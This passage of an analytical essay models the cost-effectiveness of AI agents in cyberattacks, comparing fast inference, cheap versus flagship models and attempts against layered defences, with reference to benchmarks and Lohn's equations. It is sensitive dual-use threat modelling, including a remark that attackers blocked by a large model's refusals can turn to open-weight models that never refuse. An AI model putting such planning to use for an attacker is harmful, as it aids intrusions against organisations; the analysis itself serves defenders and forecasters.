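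These delays limit how soon one operation can finish, but they have much less effect on how many operations an attacker can run. An agent waiting for someone to open a message uses no tokens, so an extortion gang can start on another victim in the meantime. For a gang with plenty of targets, long delays are a reason to buy more agents at the standard price. A spy agency with one target can't fill the time this way.

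### When speed is worth more than number

Faster inference is worth paying for when an operation is long, hard to divide among agents and up against a deadline. Suppose an attempt takes 20 hours at standard speed, including four hours outside the model, and the attacker can afford to run either 100 standard attempts or 50 fast ones in parallel. At 2.5 times the speed, an attempt takes 10.4 hours. If the defender closes the way in after 24 hours, all the attempts finish in time at either speed, so paying for speed only halves their number. If the defender closes it after 12 hours, none of the standard attempts finishes but all 50 fast ones do. With an independent 5% chance of success per attempt, the fast agents would then have a 92% chance of at least one success.

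The speed-up that an attacker needs is

model time at standard speed ÷ (deadline − time outside the model)

To meet a 12-hour deadline, inference must be 16 ÷ 8, or 2, times as fast. A six-hour deadline requires it to be 8 times as fast, which is far beyond fast mode, and no speed is enough for a deadline of four hours or less. Once agents are fast enough to finish, the attacker usually does better to spend the rest of its money on more attempts. But the attacker rarely knows the deadline, so some extra speed can be useful in case it is shorter than expected.

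An attacker's deadlines differ greatly between stages of an attack. In Heelan's experiment, an agent took just over three hours to produce the hardest exploit, so even at standard speed it would finish before an organisation that patches weekly had installed the fix. Once an intruder is inside a network, a security team might respond within an hour, and a few minutes can decide the outcome. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code users recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where speed matters less. That advice is sensible for most work and probably holds for an attacker's preparations too, but it does not hold when a defender could intervene.

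An attacker can change speed partway through an operation. On a switch to the faster speed, Anthropic charges the fast price for reading the whole history again, because the two speeds have separate caches. This costs $4 for an Opus 5.5 agent with a history of 500,000 tokens. A forecaster who assumes one speed and one price throughout may therefore overestimate the cost of a fast intrusion.

Defenders can buy the same speed. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast in incident response to read logs, diagnose the problem and help prepare repairs, while people remain responsible for judgement and for deploying the repairs. Amdahl's law applies to defenders too. If people account for 30 minutes of a 60-minute response, no model can cut the total below 30 minutes. Lohn's equations imply that the chance of one attack getting through doesn't change if attack and defence speed up by the same factor, although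 faster attackers can also make more attempts. Attackers gain the most from speed against organisations that still have to wake someone up to respond.

### How fast are real intrusions?

The security firm CrowdStrike publishes a yearly average for breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another machine. In its 2026 Global Threat Report, the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes. The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 minutes in 2024. AI can't explain the whole drop, because 50 of the 69 minutes came off by 2024, before agents could do much of this work. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. An agent probably wasn't responsible for it, since at 50 tokens per second it could write only 1,350 tokens in that time. A script prepared in advance is more plausible.

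Breakout is only one stage of a breach, so a whole breach takes longer. Gulf News reports that Anthropic investigated attackers who used AI agents and found breaches that took two to three hours. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token (a digital key) to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, an attacker stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. Individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, and the most autonomous systems worked on several victims for hours or days with little supervision.

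These cases show that attackers using agents can finish a breach in an afternoon, but they are weaker evidence that AI is the reason for the speed. Many of the attacks began with common weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices, which would also have saved a human team time. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic describes breaches that it detected and doesn't compare them with similar ones carried out by people alone, so the average time saved is unknown.

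There is even less evidence that faster inference contributed. At 50 tokens per second, an agent can write 540,000 tokens in three hours, enough for more than 2,000 steps of 250 tokens if it never has to wait, so standard speed could have been enough. The saving more likely came from agents working without breaks between steps and from several working at once, which agents can do at any speed.

Faster inference could still shorten such breaches. If the model was working for half of a three-hour breach, fast mode would have cut the total to about 2.1 hours, and no speedup could have cut it below 1.5 hours. If the model was working for 90% of the time, fast mode would have cut the total to about 1.4 hours, and the minimum would have been 18 minutes. A defender who needs an hour to respond would be in time at any inference speed in the first case, but could be too late in the second if the model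 were fast enough.

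## Are many small models better than a few large ones?

An attacker can choose a cheaper model and make more attempts instead of paying extra for speed. "Small" and "large" here mean cheap and expensive to run. Price tends to rise with the number of parameters a model uses for each token, but many companies don't publish that number.

Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p_L for the large model and p_S for the small one. If attempts are independent, n attempts by the small model all fail with probability (1 − p_S)^n. They match one attempt by the large model when this equals 1 − p_L, so the break-even number is

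n = ln(1 − p_L) ÷ ln(1 − p_S)

The small model is better value if an attempt by the large model costs more than n times as much as an attempt by the small one. In the table, the large model succeeds 60% of the time and costs 20 times as much per attempt.

| Small model's success rate per attempt | Attempts needed to match the large model | Chance of success with 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 88% |
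| 5% | 18 | 64% |
| 2% | 46 | 33% |
| 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

The small model does slightly better than the large one if 5% of its attempts succeed, but much worse if only 2% do. The two break even at about 4.5%. For an attacker who makes attempts one at a time and stops at the first success, the break-even rate falls to 3%, because that attacker compares costs per success and 3% is a twentieth of the large model's 60%.

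Two complications favour the large model. The small model does worse than the large one if its average success rate of 5% comes from a 10% chance on half the targets and no chance on the rest, because twenty attempts then succeed on only 44% of targets. It also does worse if each attempt carries a 5% risk of ending the whole operation, which caps its chance of success at 50%.

The formula also requires the price per attempt, and a model that is cheap per token can be expensive per attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Flash, one of the cheapest models per token, averaged 145 tool calls per hacking challenge, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, so the "small" model cost slightly more per attempt.

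### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and restricted access to the model. The security company AISLE replied that much cheaper models could do much of the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, mostly open-weight models. All eight recognised the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

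Only one of the eight models fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and one called the code robust. AISLE had also chosen the function for the models and sometimes hinted at what to look for, so Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in an unaided search. The test shows that small models can recognise some serious flaws when they are given the right code to examine.

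Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed much of that help. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, asked three flagship models and two that it classes as open-source to find the same two flaws, with eight runs per model. When given the whole file, no model found either flaw reliably. GPT-5.4 did best on the FreeBSD flaw, naming it as the main problem in 2 of 8 runs. When given only the function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 identified the flaw and part of its mechanism in all 8 runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in 6.

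Semgrep's headline says no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". This is a fair summary of the whole-file test but too harsh on the single-function FreeBSD results. Semgrep gave no run full marks there because none stated the size of the memory error, a detail an attacker could work out later. On the OpenBSD function, no model identified all three conditions behind the flaw in more than 2 of 8 runs, and one of those runs concluded that the code was safe.

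The two tests therefore conflict less than their headlines do. Both suggest that finding the right function is much harder than judging it, for large and small models alike. Neither shows whether many cheap attempts would be enough, because eight runs are too few to distinguish a small p from zero.

### Searching everything

Fort's *System Over Model* describes an automated pipeline from AISLE that addresses the problem of finding the right place to look by reading every file in a program separately. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, searches the file for flaws, and reviews each suspected flaw several times before making a final decision. The pipeline can't run code or choose where to look next.

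Fort first tried the scaffold on the 1,653-line file that contained the showcased FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, found the flaw in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4-nano in 2 and Qwen3-32B in 1. These results are much better than the whole-file results in Semgrep's test, even though several of the models were weaker, so the scaffold probably made a large difference. It had some advantage on this flaw because Fort had tuned its prompts for memory errors in C and C++.

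He then ran GPT-5.4-nano on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. After ten hours it had flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. Fort's team, helped by coding assistants, reviewed the 30 to 40 that the pipeline rated most likely to be real, and several were. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one. The weekend's experiments, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in total model fees.

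This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws in important software without anyone pointing them to the right function, but weaker evidence that they can replace large ones. Fort doesn't report running a large model over the same kernel, so we don't know how many flaws the cheap one missed. The pipeline reliably found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had discovered in the encryption library OpenSSL. Fort also doesn't claim that the pipeline rediscovered the subtle OpenBSD flaw. AISLE sells a system of this kind, so it has a commercial reason to argue that the system matters more than the model.

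### The price of false alarms

Fort added a test after a critic pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. When AISLE gave the repaired function to seven models, they wrongly called it vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. At that rate, a search through 10,000 sound functions and one flawed one would raise about 6,800 false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B had been wrong about the repaired function every time, but it was right in 3 of 3 runs in the later pipeline, where the scaffold made it review its own findings.

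Large models raise false alarms too. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), leading models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of sound functions, while a model specialised for security wrongly flagged 9.7%. A more expensive model therefore does not guarantee fewer false alarms.

The full cost of finding a real flaw is

(cost of the search + number of reports × cost of checking one) ÷ number of real flaws

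*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 known flaws and counted 3.4 to 4.1 distinct reports for each flaw that a model rediscovered. Some of the extra reports may also have been real flaws. If checking a report takes $50 of a person's time, checking costs $170 to $205 per rediscovered flaw. Tokens for the best-value combination of models cost less than $1 per flaw. At these prices, halving the number of reports to check would nearly halve the total cost, while using an even cheaper model would save almost nothing.

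An attacker can avoid much of this work by checking reports automatically, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. But small models seem much weaker at writing exploits than at spotting flaws. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

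Kimi K3's zero successes in 41 tasks are still compatible with an average success rate of up to about 7%. If its success rate were 7% on every task, ten attempts with Kimi K3 would match one attempt by the best models.

### Broad searches

Small models do best in broad searches, where an attacker needs any serious flaw rather than a particular one. In *HoF-Bench*, the best single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes that cost $128. Twelve passes divided among three cheaper models found 70 for $66. Different models miss different flaws, so mixing them lowers the correlation between attempts. Even so, ten models given four passes each and a briefing like the one in AISLE's pipeline missed 11 flaws, nine of them in C, the language of most operating systems.

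Simecek and colleagues work at AISLE, whose own system originally found all 95 flaws. That probably favours models in a similar scaffold. The models were also told which files to examine, and the study had no large model for comparison.

*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) compares small and large models on 54 known flaws in Java programs. Flagship models exploited 37 to 41 for $2,429 to $3,051. Lightweight models exploited 26 or 27 for between a seventeenth and a twelfth of the cost, and GLM-5, an open-weight model, exploited 35 for $392. If every flaw were equally hard and retries were independent, two attempts with GLM-5 would exploit more flaws than the best flagship for about a quarter of the price. If GLM-5 cannot exploit the flaws it missed, however often it retries, the attacker needs a flagship for them, and going from 35 flaws to 41 costs about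 $440 per extra flaw, compared with GLM-5's average of $11.

Large models have a clearer advantage on a harder test. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had agents look for unknown flaws in 12 parts of Windows without source code or hints. Agents had to demonstrate each flaw with a crash, which an automatic judge then reproduced. Each model could write up to 3 million tokens per target. In the table, serious flaws are those the judge classified as possibly letting an attacker run code remotely or gain extra privileges.

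| Model | Flaws found | Serious flaws | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 24 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 18 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 5 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | 9 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | 2 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | 5 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 1 | $92 | $23 |

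The better choice between Sol and DeepSeek depends on the budget. DeepSeek found 19 flaws for $208. Sol's first 51 cost about $1,500, so at that rate it would find only seven for the same money. But DeepSeek soon began to run out of flaws it could find. It found 10 with its first million tokens per target, 7 with the second and 2 with the third, while Sol found 51, 22 and 43.

An attacker could repeat DeepSeek's search about 21 times for the price of Sol's. To match Sol's total, each repeat would have to find between five and six new flaws on average. To match its number of serious flaws, each would have to find just over one new serious flaw. That seems possible if the agent searches different parts of the code each time, but not if it keeps finding the same flaws. Kim and colleagues ran each model once per target in this comparison, so they couldn't measure how much the findings from repeated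 runs overlap.

Inspecting all the code may not be enough to find its flaws. GLM 5.3 inspected 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a flaw, but it reported flaws in only 13 of them. More copies would help only if some of them could demonstrate the flaws in the rest.

More expensive models don't reliably get better results. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna in the same scaffold but matched 11 fewer known flaws. In another scaffold, Opus 5 cost 4.2 times as much as Sonnet 5 and matched 12 more. A forecaster therefore can't use a model's price to estimate p.

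### Verification and investigation

Small models can also do well when someone has divided the work into narrow questions. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) had models check a fixed list of suspected flaws in Pillow, an image-processing library. One run cost about $161 with GPT-5-mini and about $900 with GPT-5.5. Ten GPT-5-mini runs together covered 97–99% of what each stronger model had found, but they cost about $1,610. For $900, an attacker would get only five or six runs and somewhat less coverage. The study also covered only one program, and the repeated runs did not test whether the reported flaws were real.

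Other tasks depend more on choosing the right evidence. *Beyond Success Rate* compares hacking challenges from Cybench with 31 questions from a defensive exercise, in which an agent searches a company's logs to reconstruct an attack. On the hacking challenges, more spending brought cheap open-weight models close to proprietary ones. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% and Kimi K3 86.3%, compared with 94.1% for GPT-5.5 and 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek was still solving new challenges after more than 800 tool calls, while most models levelled off by about 50.

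Persistence helped much less in the defensive exercise. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with 603 tool calls and $29, while DeepSeek earned 73.0% with 4,450 calls and $44. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit raised its score by less than one percentage point. *Beyond Success Rate* attributes this to agents that kept searching after they had missed the key evidence. Not all open-weight models scored this low, since Kimi K3 earned 87.1%.

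The defensive scores should be read with some caution because the exercise is old and public. Opus 4.8 could earn half the points without any tools, which suggests it had seen some of the answers in training. That does not as easily explain why DeepSeek failed to improve with more spending. If other exercises show the same lack of improvement, defenders will find it harder than attackers to make up for a weaker model by using more tokens.

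The same study shows how safeguards can change the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9.4% of the hacking challenges because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. It solved 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the account, although other conditions may also have changed. DeepSeek never refused. For an attacker who can't get past a large model's safeguards, p_L in the formula is close to zero, and a modest open-weight model is the better choice at almost any price.

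### Long attacks and the open-weight lag

Small models tend to do worse as attacks get longer, because an agent has to get through every stage. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate comes from GLM-5.2's results on narrow tasks. On cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

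When two models both always succeed at a task, the cheaper one is the better choice. On such narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek didn't get as far as the older Sonnet 4.5, and if it can't pass some stage of the attack, none of the 71 attempts will get past it.

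AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it includes few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. The estimate compares them with closed models that predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a forecaster can't use it to predict how soon open-weight models will catch up with those two.

Early results from Kimi K3, released in July 2026, suggest that the lag behind the most capable closed models is much shorter when measured by first success than by equal reliability. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones three months after Mythos Preview became available to selected users, but in only 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 for those models. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

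At these success rates, the break-even formula equates 9 attempts by Kimi K3 with one attempt by a model that succeeds 60% of the time. Kimi K3 would be cheaper only if the stronger model cost more than nine times as much per attempt. In the Windows search, Sol's bill was only 1.7 times Kimi K3's. The calculation is very uncertain because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a p from 0.3% to 45%, which gives a break-even number between 2 and about 360.

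### Mixing small and large models

An attacker doesn't have to choose one size for the whole job. It can try the small model first and pass only the failures to the large one. If an attempt costs c_S with the small model and c_L with the large one, the average cost per target is

c_S + (1 − p_S) × c_L

Trying the small model first and switching to the large one if it fails is cheaper than using the large model alone whenever p_S is greater than c_S ÷ c_L, which is 5% if the large model costs 20 times as much. Suppose the small model succeeds 80% of the time on half the targets and never on the rest. Trying it first cuts the average cost by 35%, and the attacker breaks into at least as many targets as with the large model alone. The small model's weakness on hard targets matters much less here, because it wastes only one cheap attempt on each. The attacker needs a verifier to know when to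 switch, and the method works only if a failed attempt does no harm.

When searching for flaws, the attacker can instead have the small model read all the code and the large model check only what the small one flags. If the small model flags a share f of the code, the cost for each piece is c_S + f × c_L. If the large model is again 20 times as expensive, flagging 68% of the code, as AISLE's models did with the repaired function, saves only 27% compared with having the large model read everything, while flagging 1% saves 94%. But the large model never checks code that the small one doesn't flag, so this arrangement can miss the subtle flaws that a large model is best at finding.

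The first filter may not need a general-purpose model. Semgrep reports that using conventional code analysis to pick out suspicious places consistently beat asking a model about whole files, though it sells tools for such analysis. *Antares* (2026) describes compact models trained only to locate flaws. Its developers estimate that a complete evaluation costs less than $1 in computing, compared with more than $100 for leading commercial models.

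Mixing small and large models is harder inside a live network. An attacker can't safely try the small model first if its failure might alert the defenders, so the attacker has to decide in advance which steps need the large one. Small models are best suited to work the attacker can do on its own computers, such as searching code or sorting stolen files. For a step the attacker can try only once, the large model may be worth using even if it costs much more.

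## How much do more and faster attackers gain against layered defences?

Few organisations depend on a single defence. An intruder may have to get past a password, a firewall, a malware scanner, limits on what each account can do and staff who investigate odd behaviour. Security specialists call this defence in depth, and the success rates in earlier sections mostly come from targets without it. Lohn models what more numerous and faster attackers gain against many layers, and finds that a few more layers can offset an enormous increase in attempts. The algebra in one of his examples is wrong, and the broader result depends on what the layers have in common and how well defenders repair them.

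### Attempts against layers

Suppose that m layers stand between an attacker and its goal, and that each fails with probability q against any one attempt. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability q^m. This takes the place of p in the earlier formula, so the chance that at least one of A independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q^m)^A

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, about one attempt in 4,600 succeeds, and five attempts have a 0.1% chance of at least one success. Adding a layer keeps that chance the same if attackers make 2.3 times as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.43). The table gives the number of layers that would keep the chance of a breach at 0.1%, rounded to the nearest whole number.

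| Independent attempts | Layers needed if q is 0.43 | Layers needed if q is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 27 |
| 1 million | 25 | 41 |
| 1 billion | 33 | 54 |

Going from five attempts to a billion multiplies the attacker's work by 200 million but only a little more than triples the number of layers the defender needs. Lohn gives every layer the same failure probability, q. This is a cautious choice because, for a given average q, an attempt is most likely to get through when all the layers are equally weak. For example, two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attempts, while a perfect layer and a useless one have the same average q but let none through.

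The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts by today's worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) aren't, because every copy tries the same thing, so nearly all of them fail or succeed together on a given target. Lohn asks what would happen if attacking agents were creative enough to vary their approach. Copies of one language model would probably vary more than worms but less than fully independent attackers, so a million attempts by them would count as fewer than a million independent ones.

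The paper writes p for q, and one passage wrongly says that defenders who could check more alerts would increase this probability, when they would reduce it.

### What a better model is worth

Doubling the number of attempts at most doubles the chance of a breach. A more intelligent model raises q, the chance of getting past a layer, at every layer, and the gains multiply. With ten layers, raising q from 0.43 to 0.6 increases an attempt's chance of success from about 0.02% to 0.6%, which has about the same effect as making 28 times as many attempts. The same improvement multiplies an attempt's chance by 1.4 against one layer, about 5 against five layers and about 780 against twenty.

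Adding layers therefore favours large models over small ones. If the large model costs 20 times as much per attempt and raises q from 0.43 to 0.6, many attempts with the small model are better value against up to eight layers. The two are about equal at nine, and the large model is better value beyond that. Each extra layer also helps the defender less against the large model, because it offsets a 1.7-fold increase in attempts rather than a 2.3-fold one.

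Against ten layers, doubling the token budget of each attempt helps an attacker more than doubling the number of attempts if the larger budget raises q by more than about 7%, from 0.43 to 0.46. On AISI's challenges, each doubling of the budget added about 5 percentage points to the success rate. If q rose by the same amount, from 0.43 to 0.48, each attempt would be three times as likely to succeed.

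These figures illustrate the mathematics and don't describe any real model. The 0.43 is the value at which ten layers hold five attackers' combined chance of success to 0.1%, not something Lohn measured. A forecaster would need q for a particular model against particular defences, but the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation, says there are no widely accepted frameworks for measuring how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks.

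### When speed matters

Defenders can also use layers to slow an intruder down until someone finds it. In Lohn's model of this strategy, the attacker takes a time τ to get past each layer, and defenders discover intruders at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting past all m layers undiscovered is

e^(−λτm)

If λτ is 1, defenders take as long on average to find an intruder as the intruder takes to pass a layer. The intruder then gets past one layer 37% of the time and ten layers 0.0045% of the time.

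When attack and defence speed up equally, λτ doesn't change, so the attackers gain only by making more attempts per month. In Lohn's example, λτ is 1 and 1,000 attackers keep trying for 100,000 times as long as it takes to pass one layer. The target needs 25 layers to keep the chance of any breach at 0.1%, and would need 39 if both sides became a million times faster.

Lohn's derivation of this result contains a harmless error. To count the attempts, Lohn needs the average number of layers an attempt reaches before defenders find it. If an attempt passes each layer with probability q, that average is 1 ÷ (1 − q) for a long series of layers. Here q is e^(−λτ), so the average should be 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−λτ)), but the paper uses 1 ÷ e^(−λτ). When λτ is 1, the correct formula gives 1.7 times as many attempts, so the defender needs about half a layer more. Both formulas give 25 and 39 layers after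 rounding up.

Speed helps far more when only the attacker gets faster. If the attacker passes each layer k times as quickly, its chance of staying undiscovered becomes the kth root of what it was. Against ten layers with λτ = 1, an attacker that becomes 2.5 times faster raises its chance from 0.0045% to 1.8%, about 400 times. With Anthropic's fast mode, if a fifth of the time is spent on work outside the model, the whole attack is only about 1.9 times faster and the chance rises about 120 times. An attacker on a fixed hourly budget would have to give up four-fifths of its agents to use fast mode, which is a small loss by comparison.

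Assuming a constant rate of discovery probably overstates the benefit of speed. Some defences find intruders by chance over time, but others react to what an intruder does, so a faster intruder sets off alerts sooner. If discovery depended only on the number of actions, λ would rise in proportion to the attacker's speed, and going faster would give no advantage. Attackers who deliberately go slowly seem to believe that their risk of discovery depends more on their actions than on elapsed time.

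Defenders can also increase τ by slowing the attacker down. In one business network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI defender slowed the attacker's progress by a factor of three. In Lohn's model, if λ stayed the same, that would cube the attacker's chance of getting through undiscovered, so a 10% chance would become 0.1%. The attacker still compromised 55% as many machines as it had without a defender.

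### Attackers that learn

So far each attempt has started from scratch. Lohn also considers an attacker that keeps its progress, so it has to break each layer only once. With ten layers and q at 0.43, this attacker needs about 23 attempts on average (10 ÷ 0.43), compared with about 4,600 for one that starts again each time. Layers alone can't stop an attacker that keeps its progress, because the number of attempts it needs grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Extra layers just give defenders more chances to notice it.

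Suppose that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d, then expel the attacker and repair every layer. The attacker gets past a layer if it succeeds before one of its failures gives it away, which happens with probability

q ÷ (q + d(1 − q))

This is the earlier p ÷ (p + d), adjusted because only failures can now end the operation. The chance of getting past all m layers is this number raised to the power m.

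Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, so q is 5%, and d is also 5%. He puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%. But under the formula above, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting past each layer and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting past all 15. Four or five of the 100,000 should then succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%. If defenders can notice successful attempts as well as failed ones, it falls to 87%.

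The difference arises because Lohn uses the average number of failures instead of the full distribution. An attacker fails 19 times per layer on average, or 285 times in all, and the chance that 285 failures all go unnoticed is about 1 in 2.2 million. But some attackers get lucky and break the layers much faster than average, which gives defenders far fewer chances to catch them. These attackers cause most of the breaches, and 100,000 attackers are enough to include several of them.

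With 22 layers instead of 15, the chance of a breach falls below 5%, so the general lesson holds. But the correction changes the advice on where to invest, because Lohn finds that doubling the number of layers, the number of attempts needed to get through each layer or the rate of detection would help about equally, while in the corrected calculation doubling the number of layers helps the most.

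| Change to the defence | Chance of a breach, Lohn's formula | Chance of a breach, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 99% |
| Twice as many layers | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |
| Each layer takes twice as many attempts | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| Twice the chance of noticing a failure | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |

A better model again helps much more than extra copies. If it doubled q to 10%, each attacker would be 85 times as likely to get through the fifteen layers. If it instead halved d by being stealthier, each would be 66 times as likely. Doubling the number of attackers would only double the expected number of breaches.

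### Agents that share what they find

Lohn assumes that attackers don't tell one another which layers they have broken, because defenders might overhear and repair those layers. That is plausible for rival gangs, but a thousand agents working for one operator have no reason to withhold this information from each other.

Whether sharing progress helps the attacking agents depends on what defenders do when they catch one. If defenders repair every layer, the team is like a single, faster attacker, and all the agents lose their progress when one makes a mistake. If defenders only expel the agent they caught, the others continue from the same place. In Lohn's example, the team then needs only about 300 attempts to get past all fifteen layers and loses around 14 agents. A hundred agents that share progress would almost certainly succeed, whereas a hundred thousand that don't would produce only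 four or five successes.

Real defenders repair some things, but they take time. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, describes this as a race in which attackers keep breaking layers while defenders keep finding and fixing them. For the defence to hold, the number of layers has to exceed

number of attackers × (time to find and fix a layer ÷ time to find and break one)

If an agent breaks a layer every hour and defenders take ten hours to repair one, a single agent keeps about ten layers broken. A hundred agents would keep a thousand broken, which is more than any organisation has. Lohn calls this kind of repair playing "whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable against many attackers. The number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers rather than with its logarithm, so this is the case where having many agents helps attackers most.

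In the business network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a small defending model called alias2-mini spotted the intruder ten times faster than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did, but the intruder still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The small model never replaced the passwords the intruder might have had, and it locked itself out of the systems it was defending. Some of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which sells security tools of this kind, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate this failure.

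Good repairs can also protect other targets. When defenders fix a flaw after catching one attacker, they stop every other attacker relying on it. Lohn leaves this effect out of his models. The National Academies consultation raises the hope that organisations could get something like herd immunity by sharing what they learn about attacks. The benefit would be largest against a gang that uses the same agents on thousands of victims, because each target that stops an attack could warn all the others.

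### Layers that fail together

Ten security products protect less well than ten independent layers if the same trick gets past several of them. Lohn's 2019 paper represents this with a factor f, which multiplies the chance that a layer fails when the one before it has failed. If q, the chance that the first layer fails, is 0.43 and f is 1.5, each later layer fails about 65% of the time once the layers before it have failed. An attempt against ten layers then succeeds 0.8% of the time instead of 0.02%, and the defender would need about 18 layers to bring it back down to 0.02%.

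Lohn concludes in the same paper that similarity among attackers helps defenders more than similarity among layers hurts them. The conclusion depends on a second factor, g, for attackers, which isn't on the same scale as f. With ten layers and q at 0.43, f can be as high as 2.3, but g can't exceed about 1.0002 without making the probability of a breach negative. A tiny change in g therefore has a large effect, which is little evidence of how similar real attackers are.

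A single weakness behind all the layers does more damage than a general tendency to fail together. It might be an administrator's account that can switch the other defences off. Suppose that each attempt has a chance c of finding such a weakness. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then

c + (1 − c) × q^m

which can't fall below c however many layers the defender adds. If c is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have at least a 63% chance of a breach. Without the shared weakness, 25 layers with q at 0.43 would hold the same thousand attempts to less than one in a million. With it, the fifteen layers beyond the tenth achieve almost nothing, and the defender would do much better to spend the money on protecting the account.

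A forecaster applying Lohn's formula therefore has to set m to the number of separate failures an attack requires, not the number of security products. An intruder who logs in with a valid stolen password may bypass several products at once. Lohn also notes that an exposed web service may have few lines of defence.

### Who can afford the layers?

More layers cost money and slow people down at work. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn assumes that the price of a layer is inversely proportional to q, the chance that it fails, with an adjustment because even the best defence sometimes fails. Without that adjustment, the cheapest way to reach any level of protection is to use layers that fail about 37% of the time (1 ÷ e) and change only the number of layers. Keeping the chance of a breach at 0.1% takes between eight and nine such layers against five attackers, and between fifteen and sixteen against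 5,000. The defender therefore has to spend only about 80% more to offset a thousandfold increase in the attackers' spending.

This comparison covers one route into one target. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers points out that a defender has to protect every route. Most automated security tools have cost very little to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. But the best AI needs a lot of computation for each system it examines, so its cost grows with the number of systems. An attacker can choose one system and spend heavily on it. If an attacker spends $1,000 searching one of a company's thousand services for flaws, the company has to spend $1 million to search all of them as thoroughly.

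Falling prices don't remove this disadvantage, because they help both sides equally. The disadvantage would shrink if extra searching soon stopped finding flaws, since defenders could then afford to reach that point everywhere. Withers doubts this, because complex software has a practically inexhaustible supply of flaws. The search of Windows in the last section partly supports him, as the best model was still finding plenty of flaws when it reached its token limit. He adds that the problem mainly concerns well-resourced attackers, and he doesn't claim that the evidence for a shift towards attackers outweighs the evidence that AI helps defenders.

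*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) argues that to secure a system, defenders must spend more tokens finding its flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. It puts the price of one attempt by Mythos Preview on AISI's range at $12,500 for 100 million tokens, or $125 per million. This probably overstates the cost by a wide margin, since most of an agent's tokens are text it is re-reading, which is cheap. AISI paid about $85 for a run of the same length with Anthropic's Opus models.

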